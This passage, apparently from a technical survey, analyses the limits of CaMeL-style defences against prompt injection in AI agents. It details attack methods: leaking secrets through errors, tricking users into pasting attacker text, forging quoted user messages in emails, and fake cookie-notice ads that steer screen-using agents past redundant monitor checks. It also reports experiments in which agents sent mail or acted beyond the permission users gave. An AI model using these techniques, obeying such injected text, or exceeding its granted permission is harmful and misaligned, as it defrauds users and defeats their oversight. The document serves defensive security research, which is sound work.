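Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare Acme's invoice with a private quote from a rival supplier, and then to send Acme a short acknowledgement. The planner wrote the acknowledgement in advance, so it contains nothing private and the policy allows it. But the quarantined model reads both documents, and it can return a "not enough information" result, which interrupts the program. Text planted in the invoice could make the model return that result only when the rival's price is below a certain figure. Acme then learns something about the price from whether, or when, the acknowledgement arrives.

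Each run reveals at most one yes-or-no answer, so *n* runs can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten runs could narrow a price between zero and £10,240 to a £10 range, but the user would have to run the task once for each of ten doctored invoices, which is unlikely. A single run is enough if the secret is a yes or a no, such as whether the user has a rival quote.

This gap is in M. CaMeL's confidentiality policies depend on the assumption that the tags record every route by which private information can reach an outsider, but here the absence of a message reveals the information. (Control-flow integrity alone does not cover secrecy, so for that property the leak lies outside P.) Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against CaMeL, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that the attacker triggers. The CaMeL paper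 also discusses a timing channel, which CaMeL's implementation mitigates.

CaMeL's main defence is a stricter mode of its interpreter, called STRICT. Aktagon's *CaMeL*, an unsigned summary of the design, explains that this mode deals with leaks through loops. If a program makes one harmless request for each unit of a private number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number, though no single request contains it. STRICT treats whatever happens inside a loop or a branch as dependent on the value that controls it. The requests then carry a private tag, and a policy can stop them from going to an outsider. Aktagon adds that errors remain a partial leak, because a halted run still reveals one bit.

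Tallam and Miller suggest several further measures:

- Replace errors with an ordinary value that records success or failure, so that the program continues in the same way in both cases.
- Cap the number of repetitions, or combine repeated calls into one.
- Pad sensitive operations so that they always take the same time.

The first measure would help in the Acme example, as long as the planner writes a program that sends the acknowledgement either way. These are established techniques in other software, but Tallam and Miller give no results for them in CaMeL.

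When tags spread more widely, policies block more legitimate calls or send more of them to the user for approval. Narisetty and colleagues also note that tracking every indirect influence conflicts with keeping the reference monitor small, because the code is larger and harder to check.

### Wrong trust labels

An attacker could also write to the user, claiming that Acme's invoices now need a special request and supplying a paragraph to paste into the assistant. The paragraph asks the assistant to pay the invoice and send a copy of the user's recent mail to an "accounts" address. When the user pastes it in, the planner treats it as the user's own request and writes a plan that calls the send-mail tool. The address counts as trusted because it came from the user, and a policy that lets users send their own mail anywhere will allow the call.

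The plan depends only on the user's input, as the guarantee requires, but the assumption in M that this input expresses what the user wants has failed. The attacker only had to send a message, which A already allows, because the user then put the attacker's text into their own input.

CaMeL's planner reads tool descriptions before it writes the plan, and the threat model treats them as trusted. Someone who publishes a tool can therefore influence the plan directly by planting text in its description. This power is outside A, because the attacker in CaMeL's guarantee controls what tools return but not how the developer describes them.

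Labels can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. A colleague's email may quote a message from Acme, and the system has to decide whether to label the quoted lines as the colleague's or Acme's. A policy may trust a message because its displayed sender is "Acme", a name that anyone can type. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed left such decisions underspecified, and they expect deployments to fail there. They describe the correct assignment of labels as an assumption on which the whole approach depends. The interpreter can propagate a label correctly through every step, but it cannot detect that the label was wrong at the start.

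Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's request before the planner reads it, by checking the reputation of any links, looking for phrases that try to override instructions and measuring how unusual the text is. They report that this takes less than five milliseconds but don't report how many attacks it catches. The screening sorts by wording, so an attack written as a polite paragraph about invoices would probably pass. Their proposal to tag values from uploaded files is more promising, because policies could then keep those values out of irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception.

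The same idea would work for pasted text. The assistant could mark it as untrusted until the user says otherwise, following the security principle that a system should be safe by default. But people often paste instructions for good reasons, and they would have to confirm each one.

### Policies that allow too much

A policy is a piece of P that a developer has written in code. If the policy permits something harmful, the system can enforce it perfectly and the harm still happens. For example, Aktagon describes a calendar policy that allows an invitation if all the participants may already read the event's details, or if the user named all the participants. When the user asks for a meeting with Bob, this policy allows the invitation whatever its description contains. That is reasonable if the user also chose the description, but the quarantined model may have written it from several documents,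 and text planted in one of them could have led the model to include a private detail from another.

If the developer intended the right rule but made an error in the policy's code, that is a failure of M instead, because the guarantee assumes that the code expresses the intended rule. The code is often the only written record of the rule, so in practice it is hard to tell a coding error from a wrong rule.

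Policy mistakes become more likely as the number of tools grows. Tallam and Miller describe organisations with hundreds of tools, where each policy is a separate Python function. Different teams duplicate rules, contradict one another and have no central place to check them. Tallam and Miller recommend a dedicated policy language with shared modules, so that a rule such as "share only within the company" is written only once. CaMeLoT's advance check does not catch a bad rule, because a plan that obeys the rule passes.

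Making every policy strict doesn't solve the problem either. Strict policies block many tasks, so operators will be tempted to add exceptions, and each exception expands what an attacker can do without violating P.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

Some requests make the system's actions depend on text that CaMeL treats as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues give a simple example: "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The planner can write this as a program with one branch. The quarantined model answers yes or no and fills in the time and place, so the worst that planted text can do through this plan is add a false meeting. With a more open request, such as "do whatever the email asks", the planner can't set out the actions in advance because they depend on what the email says. Aktagon calls this an inherent limitation of the two-model design.

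Given an open request, CaMeL can refuse, which leaves the user with nothing, or its planner can write a branch for every tool, as it did in the banking task about following a file's instructions. P holds in both cases, but in the second it rules out little, so this gap is in P itself.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this will affect more and more of what people want from agents. A system that ignores all external content will ignore the department head's genuine approval of a refund. The defender can reply that many tasks are like the meeting request, with few possible actions and limited potential damage. This is a fair argument for calendars, but it is weak for payments. Nobody has worked out in general which of these tasks an agent can do safely, and Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area.

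### Approval fatigue

When CaMeL and several similar systems block a call, they normally ask the user whether to allow it. This adds to M the assumption that a person who clicks "approve" has checked what they are approving, but users who see many requests stop checking.

The effect on the guarantee is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a user properly checks a fraction *c* of the requests and approves the rest unread, and that an attacker can cause *n* harmful requests. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

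1 − cⁿ

A careful user with c = 0.9 would approve at least one of ten harmful requests about 65% of the time. The interpreter is still deterministic, but the system as a whole, like in-band defences, becomes more likely to fail as the number of attempts rises. Real users might do better, because one strange request could make them suspicious of the next, or worse, because an attacker can choose a moment when they are busy.

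Nobody seems to have measured *c* for agents like these. Narisetty and colleagues propose that evaluations at least record how often a defence asks for approval, and that testers aim some attacks at the person who gives it. Aktagon notes that good labels on tool outputs considerably reduce the number of requests. For instance, email metadata can show that a recipient already has access to a document, so the defence doesn't need to ask for approval.

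Tallam and Miller support their tiered approvals with access-control studies in which such a scheme kept over 90% of legitimate work going and blocked every simulated attack, but those studies were not about language models. The multi-factor approval they want for the strictest tier confirms that the real user approved the payment, but the danger with Acme's invoice is that the real user approves the wrong account number.

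### The repair of WPA2

Security engineers have met gaps like these before. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens broke WPA2, the Wi-Fi security protocol. Its handshake was 14 years old and had resisted attack until then, and Vanhoef notes that it was "even proven secure". Their attack reset a packet counter and contradicted neither the handshake proof nor the encryption proof.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) recounts that Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to the original attack in 2017, with only informal arguments that they would work. The IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that got around both. One of their techniques abused a power-saving feature that seems unrelated to security.

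Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to contain the attacks. It includes the handshake, the power-saving mode and the encryption together, and separates the moment a device works out a key from the moment it starts to use it. Models of this type traditionally assume perfect encryption, but theirs lets an attacker who controls the whole network also exploit a repeated counter value. Without the countermeasures, the model reproduces the known attacks. An automated prover showed that, with certain countermeasures in place, the keys remain secret and the two devices authenticate each other.

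In the terms of the general guarantee, they gave the attacker more power in A and removed a false assumption from M. The new result covers far more than the attacks that prompted it. But it came 15 years after the first proof, and researchers learned which details mattered only from an attack.

CaMeL's interpreter could go through the same process. The WPA2 attack exploited the retransmission of a lost message, which is meant to make connections reliable. CaMeL similarly retries after a plan fails, and researchers have already found a leak in this feature. A proof that covered the planner's retries, the tags and the policies together would close gaps of this kind, and LLMbda shows that machine-checked proofs about agents are feasible.

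The comparison with Wi-Fi fails for the language models themselves. Once researchers knew which step was missing from their formal model of Wi-Fi, they could add it, because a standard of more than three thousand pages specifies what each device should do, but no standard specifies what the quarantined model should return for a given email. Researchers can therefore hope to repair side channels and interpreter errors with better proofs, but these would not stop the quarantined model from returning a misleading summary.

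### Attacks that corrupt only data

Control-flow integrity is an older idea from ordinary software. Many attacks on programs written in languages such as C exploit a bug to overwrite memory that determines which instruction runs next, so the attacker can choose what code the program runs. Control-flow defences aim to keep execution on the paths the programmer wrote.

In 2005, Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* that attackers could do as much damage without leaving those paths. They attacked real web, file-transfer and remote-login servers by changing only data, such as configuration settings, user identities and the yes-or-no values that decide whether a login succeeds. One target, the widely used file-transfer server WU-FTPD, briefly takes full administrator rights for certain operations and then returns to the rights of the logged-in user,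 whose identity it keeps in memory. The researchers overwrote that identity with the administrator's. The server still went through its normal steps, but the step that should have reduced its rights left them in place, so an ordinary user could read and replace any file.

Chen and colleagues chose programs with public source code and well-documented bugs, so their experiments show that such attacks work on real software but don't measure how often they would succeed. They also predicted that attackers would have a reason to switch to these attacks once defences made it impossible to hijack control flow, which attackers had preferred because it was easier and required little knowledge of the program.

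Defenders responded quickly with *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (2006), which observes that almost all these attacks write data to places the program never intended. Its defence checks, as the program runs, that each value came from an instruction that was supposed to write it. But *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues, 2019) found that data-only attacks could still do significant damage despite control-flow defences, and that nobody had dealt with them adequately. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) reached the same conclusion. It also notes that these attacks are Turing-complete, which means that in a suitable program an attacker can carry out any computation by choosing the data.

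With this history available, CaMeL combined control-flow integrity with tags and policies from the start. In other respects, agents are worse off than ordinary software. Data-only attacks on a server depend on a bug, so fixing the bug in WU-FTPD stops the attack on it. The Acme assistant is exposed even without a bug, because it is designed to read strangers' mail.

The 2006 defence would not help either, because it detects data that arrives by a route the programmer did not intend. The attacker's account number takes the same route as Acme's would, from the attachment to the quarantined model to the payment tool. The attack is also easier than those of Chen and colleagues, who had to study source code by hand to find the right value to corrupt, because the attacker only has to write a convincing invoice.

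## Arguments that no defence can cover everything

A changed account number gets past CaMeL because the attacker's invoice and Acme's can look exactly alike. Several researchers have tried to prove that some gap must always remain. Their results resemble a security guarantee turned round, since they range over defences instead of attackers:

**For every defence of type T, under assumptions M, some attack succeeds.**

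Such a result can rule out a whole family of defences before anyone builds them. But it does not apply to defences outside T, and it is of little use to a designer if M does not fit real systems.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers. A wrapper is a program that receives each prompt before the model does and may rewrite it. If x is the original prompt, the model receives D(x). A function f scores how badly the model behaves in response to a prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. A designer might want three things from a wrapper:

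- **Continuity:** a small change to the prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten prompt.
- **Utility preservation:** the wrapper leaves safe prompts alone, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three. They assume that f is also continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. Their proof uses open and closed sets, but the idea is easier to see along a path:

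1. Move gradually from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The score starts below τ, ends above it and never jumps, so it must equal τ somewhere. Call the first such prompt z.
2. Every prompt on the path before z is safe, so the wrapper leaves it unchanged.
3. These prompts come arbitrarily close to z. Since the wrapper is continuous, their rewritten versions must come arbitrarily close to D(z). But the rewritten versions are the prompts themselves, which approach z, so D(z) = z.
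4. The model therefore receives z, whose score is exactly τ. Completeness requires a score below τ, so the wrapper is not complete.

Giving up any one property removes the problem. A wrapper that turns every prompt into the same harmless one is continuous and complete, but useless. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone and replaces all others with a harmless one is useful and complete, but not continuous, because its output jumps at the threshold.

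The result also holds under a weaker form of utility preservation, which lets a wrapper paraphrase safe prompts as long as their scores stay the same. Some prompt will still reach the model with a score of τ.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in Lean, so there is little doubt about the deduction. But the conclusion is modest because it concerns a prompt exactly at the threshold. They acknowledge that if the model politely refuses that prompt, the failure does no harm.

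They get stronger conclusions from stronger assumptions. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, and that the wrapper stretches distances by at most a factor K. Then for every prompt x:

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · dist(x, z)

The wrapper cannot push prompts near z far below the threshold, but it may still push them far enough to be safe. Some prompts stay above the threshold only if the score rises from z more steeply than the wrapper can bring it down. This never happens if the score changes as fast in the direction the wrapper moves prompts as in any other.

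To test this last result, Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid of prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 scored above the threshold. They then designed a smooth wrapper that moved points almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did, but no designer would choose that wrapper. On the same grid, a wrapper that could jump up to eight cells left none unsafe, but it was discontinuous, so the theorem did not apply to it. Both wrappers moved points on the grid rather than rewriting real prompts.

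The theorem covers fewer defences than its name suggests. Bhatt and colleagues exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists, yes-or-no classifiers, checks on outputs and human review. Many input filters accept or reject a message instead of gradually rewriting it, so the theorem does not cover them. It also does not cover CaMeL, which limits the agent's calls instead of rewriting prompts.

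### Prompts are discrete

Prompts are finite strings of tokens, with no continuous path from one to another. The first step of the proof therefore fails for them, because the score can jump from safe to unsafe without equalling τ. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give the simplest example, in which there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties.

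They answer that any finite set of tested prompts can be placed in a connected space, with a continuous score that matches every measured value. The trilemma then holds in that space, but the point z may not correspond to any text.

For example, suppose a line runs from 0 to 1, with real prompts only at its two ends, each point's score equal to its position, and τ equal to 0.5. The wrapper leaves every point up to 0.5 unchanged and sends any point x beyond that to 1 − x. It is continuous, leaves safe points alone and turns the unsafe prompt at 1 into the safe one at 0. The theorem holds here because the wrapper fails at 0.5, but that is the only point where it fails and no prompt exists there, so the wrapper protects against every attack that anyone could type.

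Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets that needs no geometry. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. It turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u), and it leaves D(u) unchanged when somebody sends that prompt directly, so both end up as D(u). If the wrapper never merged two prompts, it would leave every unsafe prompt unsafe.

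This is not much of an obstacle, because such a filter protects the model by merging an attack with a harmless message. However, the operator needs to log the original prompt, since nobody can recover the attack from the rewritten version.

For discrete prompts, then, a perfect wrapper exists as a mathematical function if at least one prompt is safe, but it may not be feasible to find and run it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from benign ones. It also finds computational barriers to filtering outputs, a defence the trilemma does not cover. But these models were constructed for a proof, and the result does not establish that any model in use has the same property.

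*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers prompts of limited length and a designer who must stop every leak while preserving certain benign outputs. Deciding whether a suitable defence exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which means it is among the hardest in a class of problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these hardest problems. This too is a worst-case result, and a particular designer's system may be an easy case.

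### Representations inside the model

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider the model instead of a filter in front of it. They ask how well any detector could tell from a model's internal representations whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

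½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best detector would be wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker could look for those cases.

Some overlap at the input is certain in an ordinary model, because a word such as "the" has the same representation wherever it comes from. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that there is also overlap deeper in the network, where context has changed the representations. The assumption is plausible for current models, because role tags had little effect on the representations that Ye and colleagues examined. It is less obvious for a design such as ASIDE, which gives data tokens a different representation from the start.

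Pant and colleagues also argue that finite training cannot certify that a model will react in the same way to every encoding of the same content. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect control, a weaker claim than that every model will fail. They explicitly exclude models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and external policy engines that authorise tool calls, so their result is an argument for out-of-band defences.

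### Contextual integrity

An argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian does apply to out-of-band defences, because it depends on what information is available when an agent decides whether to act, not on whether a model or ordinary code makes the decision.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, the privacy theory they use to classify attacks. Helen Nissenbaum, who introduced the theory in 2004, holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test result to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them to cover taking actions as well as disclosing information.

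| Parameter | Question about an action | In the Acme payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | Acme, or somebody posing as Acme |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever holds the account on the invoice |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The user, who is paying, and Acme, which is owed the money |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment of a stated amount |
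| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The user's request, or a manager's approval |

An agent has to identify these values and then judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can interfere with either step. A forged approval supplies a false transmission principle. An email could instead warn that an important client will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting. Confirming may well serve the user's interests if the warning is true, but if the sender invented it, the same reasoning leads the agent to do what the attacker wants.

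Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always make up a context in which a forbidden action would be right. A defender who rejects every such context will also reject the real ones.

### Two situations that look the same

They prove part of this formally. Suppose Acme's invoices need a finance manager's approval, which reaches the assistant by email. In one situation, the manager has approved the payment, and in the other, an attacker has forged the approval. Everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, including its memory, its tools' output and the results of any checks.

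The assistant may follow any policy, including a random one. Because it receives the same information in both situations, it must pay with the same probability p in both. The probabilities of the two possible errors therefore add up to one:

Pr(pays when forged) + Pr(blocks when genuine) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the errors has a probability of at least 50%. If the policy involves no chance, one of them is certain to occur.

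Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 approvals that it cannot tell apart, and 20 of them are forged. The average results for different values of p are as follows.

| Probability of paying | Forged approvals paid | Genuine approvals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 490 |
| 0 | 0 | 980 |

There is no benefit in choosing a value between 0 and 1. If paying a forgery costs F and blocking a genuine payment costs B, the expected total cost is

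20pF + 980(1 − p)B

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. The assistant should pay everything if a forgery costs less than 49 times as much as a blocked payment, and nothing if it costs more. A company that buys stationery and a law firm that transfers house deposits could reasonably choose opposite policies.

A more capable model would not change these numbers, because there is no further evidence to find. CaMeL cannot change them either. Its policy sets p to 0 if it rejects every approval from an untrusted source, and to 1 if it accepts them all. Control-flow integrity holds in both cases because the payment was already in the plan. The same limit applies to a human clerk who sees only the email, so the proof is not evidence that agents are worse than people at spotting forgeries.

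Some conflicts between security and usefulness are avoidable, however. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), Hermon, Gupta and colleagues introduce SecFid, a benchmark of 1,168 cases that separates two ways of not obeying a planted instruction. A model can process the instruction as data, for example by translating it with the rest of a document, or it can leave it out. Ordinary benchmarks count both as successes. They report that models often carried out fewer injections by dropping more content. Further training recovered much of the lost usefulness while preserving security, at least against the fixed attacks they used. Training could help because the input contained what the model needed, which is not true of the forged approvals.

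Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar loss in SecAlign. In their test with injections from a public contest, they also asked SecAlign and the original Llama model to report anything suspicious. Neither model followed the injections, but the original reported 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%.

### Experiments with email assistants

The proof does not show how often agents face indistinguishable situations, or how well they use the evidence they have. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments mostly concern the use of evidence. The two injection classifiers that performed near chance on their paired emails were given only the emails, without the user's instructions, which would have shown that the claims of authority were false.

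The language models did see those instructions but often failed anyway. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim of authority, but also to 49.8% of the matching emails without one. Most of its errors therefore had little to do with the false claim. When the user had authorised replies, both Llama and SecAlign sent them in more than 97% of cases.

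In the adaptive test, the attacker and the target were both Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker had the target's system prompt and had to get the target to send an email when the user had asked only to read mail. It got three separate runs at each of 150 randomly chosen scenarios, with up to 15 emails per run. After each failure, a third model explained what had gone wrong, and the attacker tried again. The attacker's success rate was 96.7%, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

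The most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user in a quoted thread. In one case, the assistant correctly identified a claim of authority as unverified, but after the attacker moved the claim into a forged message, the assistant described it as something the user had said. The researchers then sent the most successful emails unchanged to other models. The emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

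These are high rates, but the set-up favoured the attacker. The assistant's instructions told it to send mail without asking the user whenever it judged that sending was appropriate. It could have avoided every error in this test by doing only what the user had asked. A CaMeL agent would have behaved this way, because a plan to summarise mail contains no call that sends any. However, it would also ignore any automatic replies that a user really had arranged.

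In another test, the attacker was not allowed to invent permission and had to rely on persuasion, for instance by stressing the harm of not replying. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as exploratory.

Two further experiments had no attacker. In the first, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, such as scheduling meetings. The colleague later asked for something else, such as forwarding a confidential file. The researchers ran 300 of these scenarios, with and without a history of one to ten legitimate requests.

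The other experiment tested whether an assistant would treat permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In one of its 100 scenarios, a paralegal asks a lawyer's assistant to update the status of a case, which the lawyer allows. The same message asks the assistant to tell an outside law firm that a contract clause is acceptable, which the lawyer has not approved. The researchers ran each scenario with and without an explicit statement that external messages need the user's approval.

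| Model | Acted outside its permission, no history | Same, with history | Sent the unapproved message, no stated boundary | Same, with a stated boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

History made the agents more careful without making them less useful, since they still carried out at least 93% of the requests that the user had allowed. The stated boundary had an even larger effect and eliminated the error in two models. These failures are not examples of the impossibility, because one sentence from the user was enough for the agents to tell apart cases they had been confusing. But they suggest that agents will often lack information that the user could easily supply, because people rarely spell out the limits of what they delegate.

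### What verification changes

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that indistinguishable situations need not exist in every deployment. Their proof assumes such a pair exists without showing that it must. Their conclusion that the problem will persist however much an agent checks also requires that, for every available set of checks, some harmful action still looks the same as an appropriate one. They argue that this will become more common as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can invent any number of contexts and each check covers only some of them. That argument is reasonable for an assistant that handles all of a person's mail, but much less certain for one that pays five known suppliers.

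An agent can verify a sender's cryptographic signature, compare a claim with a separate record or ask the user. Suppose the finance department keeps a record of approvals that outsiders cannot alter, and the assistant can use it to check 900 of the 1,000 payments. If 12 of the 20 forgeries are among those 900, the check catches them, leaving eight forgeries and 92 genuine payments among the other 100. If the assistant still pays each of these with probability p = 0.9, it pays about seven forgeries and blocks about nine genuine payments, compared with 18 and 98 without the check. The check reduces both errors, which no change to p could do.

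Attackers will probably adapt by forging only approvals that the record does not cover. If all 20 forgeries are in the unchecked group of 100, the assistant again pays 18 of them. But the company can now stop every forgery by blocking that group, which would also block 80 genuine payments instead of 980. It could then have a person phone the manager about each payment in the group.

Even without approval fatigue, asking the user helps only if the user can find out something the agent does not know. A useful request for approval would therefore name the fact to check, such as whether the manager approved the payment, and direct the user to a source that the attacker does not control.

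The result of a check also has to reach whoever makes the decision. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies how a claim's "unverified" status can disappear when one agent passes its work to another. Its controlled test keeps the action and the claim of authorisation the same, removes only the wording that marks the claim as unverified, and measures the effect on a monitor further along. If a mail agent reports "the manager approved the payment" instead of "an email claims that the manager approved it", the payment agent can no longer tell whether the approval was confirmed, even though the system had that information. Labels that travel with the data, like CaMeL's capability tags, can preserve it if every agent in the chain passes them on.

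## Attacks that keep to the approved plan

CaMeL's tags and policies depend on tools with clear meanings. A policy can stop a payment because the call names the payment tool and lists an account number. Many agents instead operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents in January 2026 and kept its control-flow integrity, so every action still belongs to a plan made from trusted input. While adapting it, they found a class of attack, which they named branch steering, that leaves the plan unchanged.

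### Plans for a screen

Suppose the Acme assistant has no payment tool and has to pay through the bank's website. The planner must still write the whole program before any model looks at the screen. A browser may or may not be open, the user may or may not be logged in, and a cookie notice may cover the payment form, so the program needs a branch for each possibility. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. The program can deal with many of these facts one at a time, but it needs a response to each.

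Foerster and colleagues compared plans for AgentDojo with plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They analysed 242 AgentDojo plans and 886 OSWorld plans of each kind.

| Mean per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic instructions | OSWorld, final method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
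| Branches that depend on the quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in a typical OSWorld plan are fallbacks that a given run never reaches. The last row matters most for security, because an attacker who can influence the quarantined model's output has about 24 places to affect what happens next, instead of two.

In CaMeL's original setting, policies would limit the damage. Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. People write rules about deleting emails or spending money, but the agent acts by clicking at coordinates, and a click at the same coordinates can open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking individual actions doesn't help much. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from going straight to a website,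 it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

The screen may also mislead the agent. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes agents that approve an action because they misread the screen, or because it changed after they looked and before they clicked. Simple changes to the screen can make a routine click trigger a privileged action, and the result looks like an ordinary mistake.

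Control-flow integrity is therefore a weaker guarantee for agents that use a mouse than for agents that call named tools. It ensures that a tool-calling agent makes only the payments in its plan, but an agent limited to planned clicks can still click the wrong button.

### Observe, verify, act

Foerster and colleagues taught the planner to build its programs from a repeated sequence:

1. **Observe.** A quarantined model that can read images describes the current screen in a short text.
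2. **Verify.** Another quarantined call compares the description with a condition that the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible". It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the branch for that answer and clicks or types. It then checks whether the screen has changed, so that the program can retry if nothing happened.

The planner receives neither the description nor the answer. Its standing instructions include routines that most tasks need, such as dismissing cookie notices and recovering from a missed click. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, this method raised the number completed from 11 to 35.

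The agent's best result, 57% of frontier performance, comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence in at most 15 steps. With Claude reading the screen inside the two-model design, the agent solved 62 of these tasks when it had five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The higher figure applies in practice only if something can recognise the successful attempt, and an assistant can't safely try to pay an invoice five times.

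Foerster and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but they allowed three attempts with the defence and one without it. With one attempt per task in both setups, the small model UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks alone and 51 inside the two-model design.

### How branch steering works

Most plans for the web contain a step like "if a cookie notice is visible, find the accept button and click it". An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model identifies the advertisement as a notice and outputs its position, the interpreter clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The advertisement contains no instruction to the agent, and every step was in the plan. The attack works because the cookie step applies to whatever is on the screen when it runs. The planner can't restrict it to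 a genuine notice on a particular page, because it has no information about which page the agent has reached.

In a second attack, Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of an advertisement so that UI-TARS misread the rest of the page. The user had asked for a database of natural products, but the agent clicked on a link to a particular drug and gave a plausible reason for doing so. The agent never clicked on the advertisement itself, so a check for clicks on advertisements would not have caught the attack.

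Both attacks resemble data-only attacks on ordinary software, such as one in *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) that overwrites a program's record of whether a user has logged in.

What an attacker can gain depends on what the plan contains. Foerster and colleagues rank the possible goals by difficulty:

- Sending the agent to another site, or into a dead end where the task fails, takes one false reading of the screen.
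- Moving money requires a task that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in, and at least two false readings that fit together, for example of the recipient field and the confirm button.
- Stealing data requires a plan that both reads the data and sends something out, and the attacker has to corrupt both steps.
- Adding an action that no branch of the plan contains is impossible.

This ranking is reassuring for most browsing, but it underestimates the risk to the Acme assistant. The assistant's plan already includes a payment, so an attack that changes the account number on the invoice works even if the assistant reads the screen correctly.

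### Checking one model with another

Foerster and colleagues had no policies to enforce, so they tried redundancy. In their first check, another model receives the page's underlying structure and checks whether the proposed click fits the planner's instruction. The second check adds a model from a different vendor, which examines both the structure and the screenshot. They hoped that an attack that fools one model would not fool another. If either check finds a problem, the run stops.

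The researchers tested the first check on fake cookie notices in plain image advertisements. They tested the second on advertisements that carry their own page code, which can defeat the first check by replacing the label "Advertisement" in the page's structure. They measured false alarms on 17 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each.

| Check | Fake notices flagged | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | False alarms among the 8 browser tasks |
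|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 3 |
| Page structure and screenshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 3 |

The samples are very small, so six detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even at 88%, an attacker who can buy many advertisements would have a good chance of success, and users would find it hard to accept false alarms on three browser tasks in eight. The altered-pixel attack got past the checks even when the researchers tuned them to favour security heavily. Running the checks also raised token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

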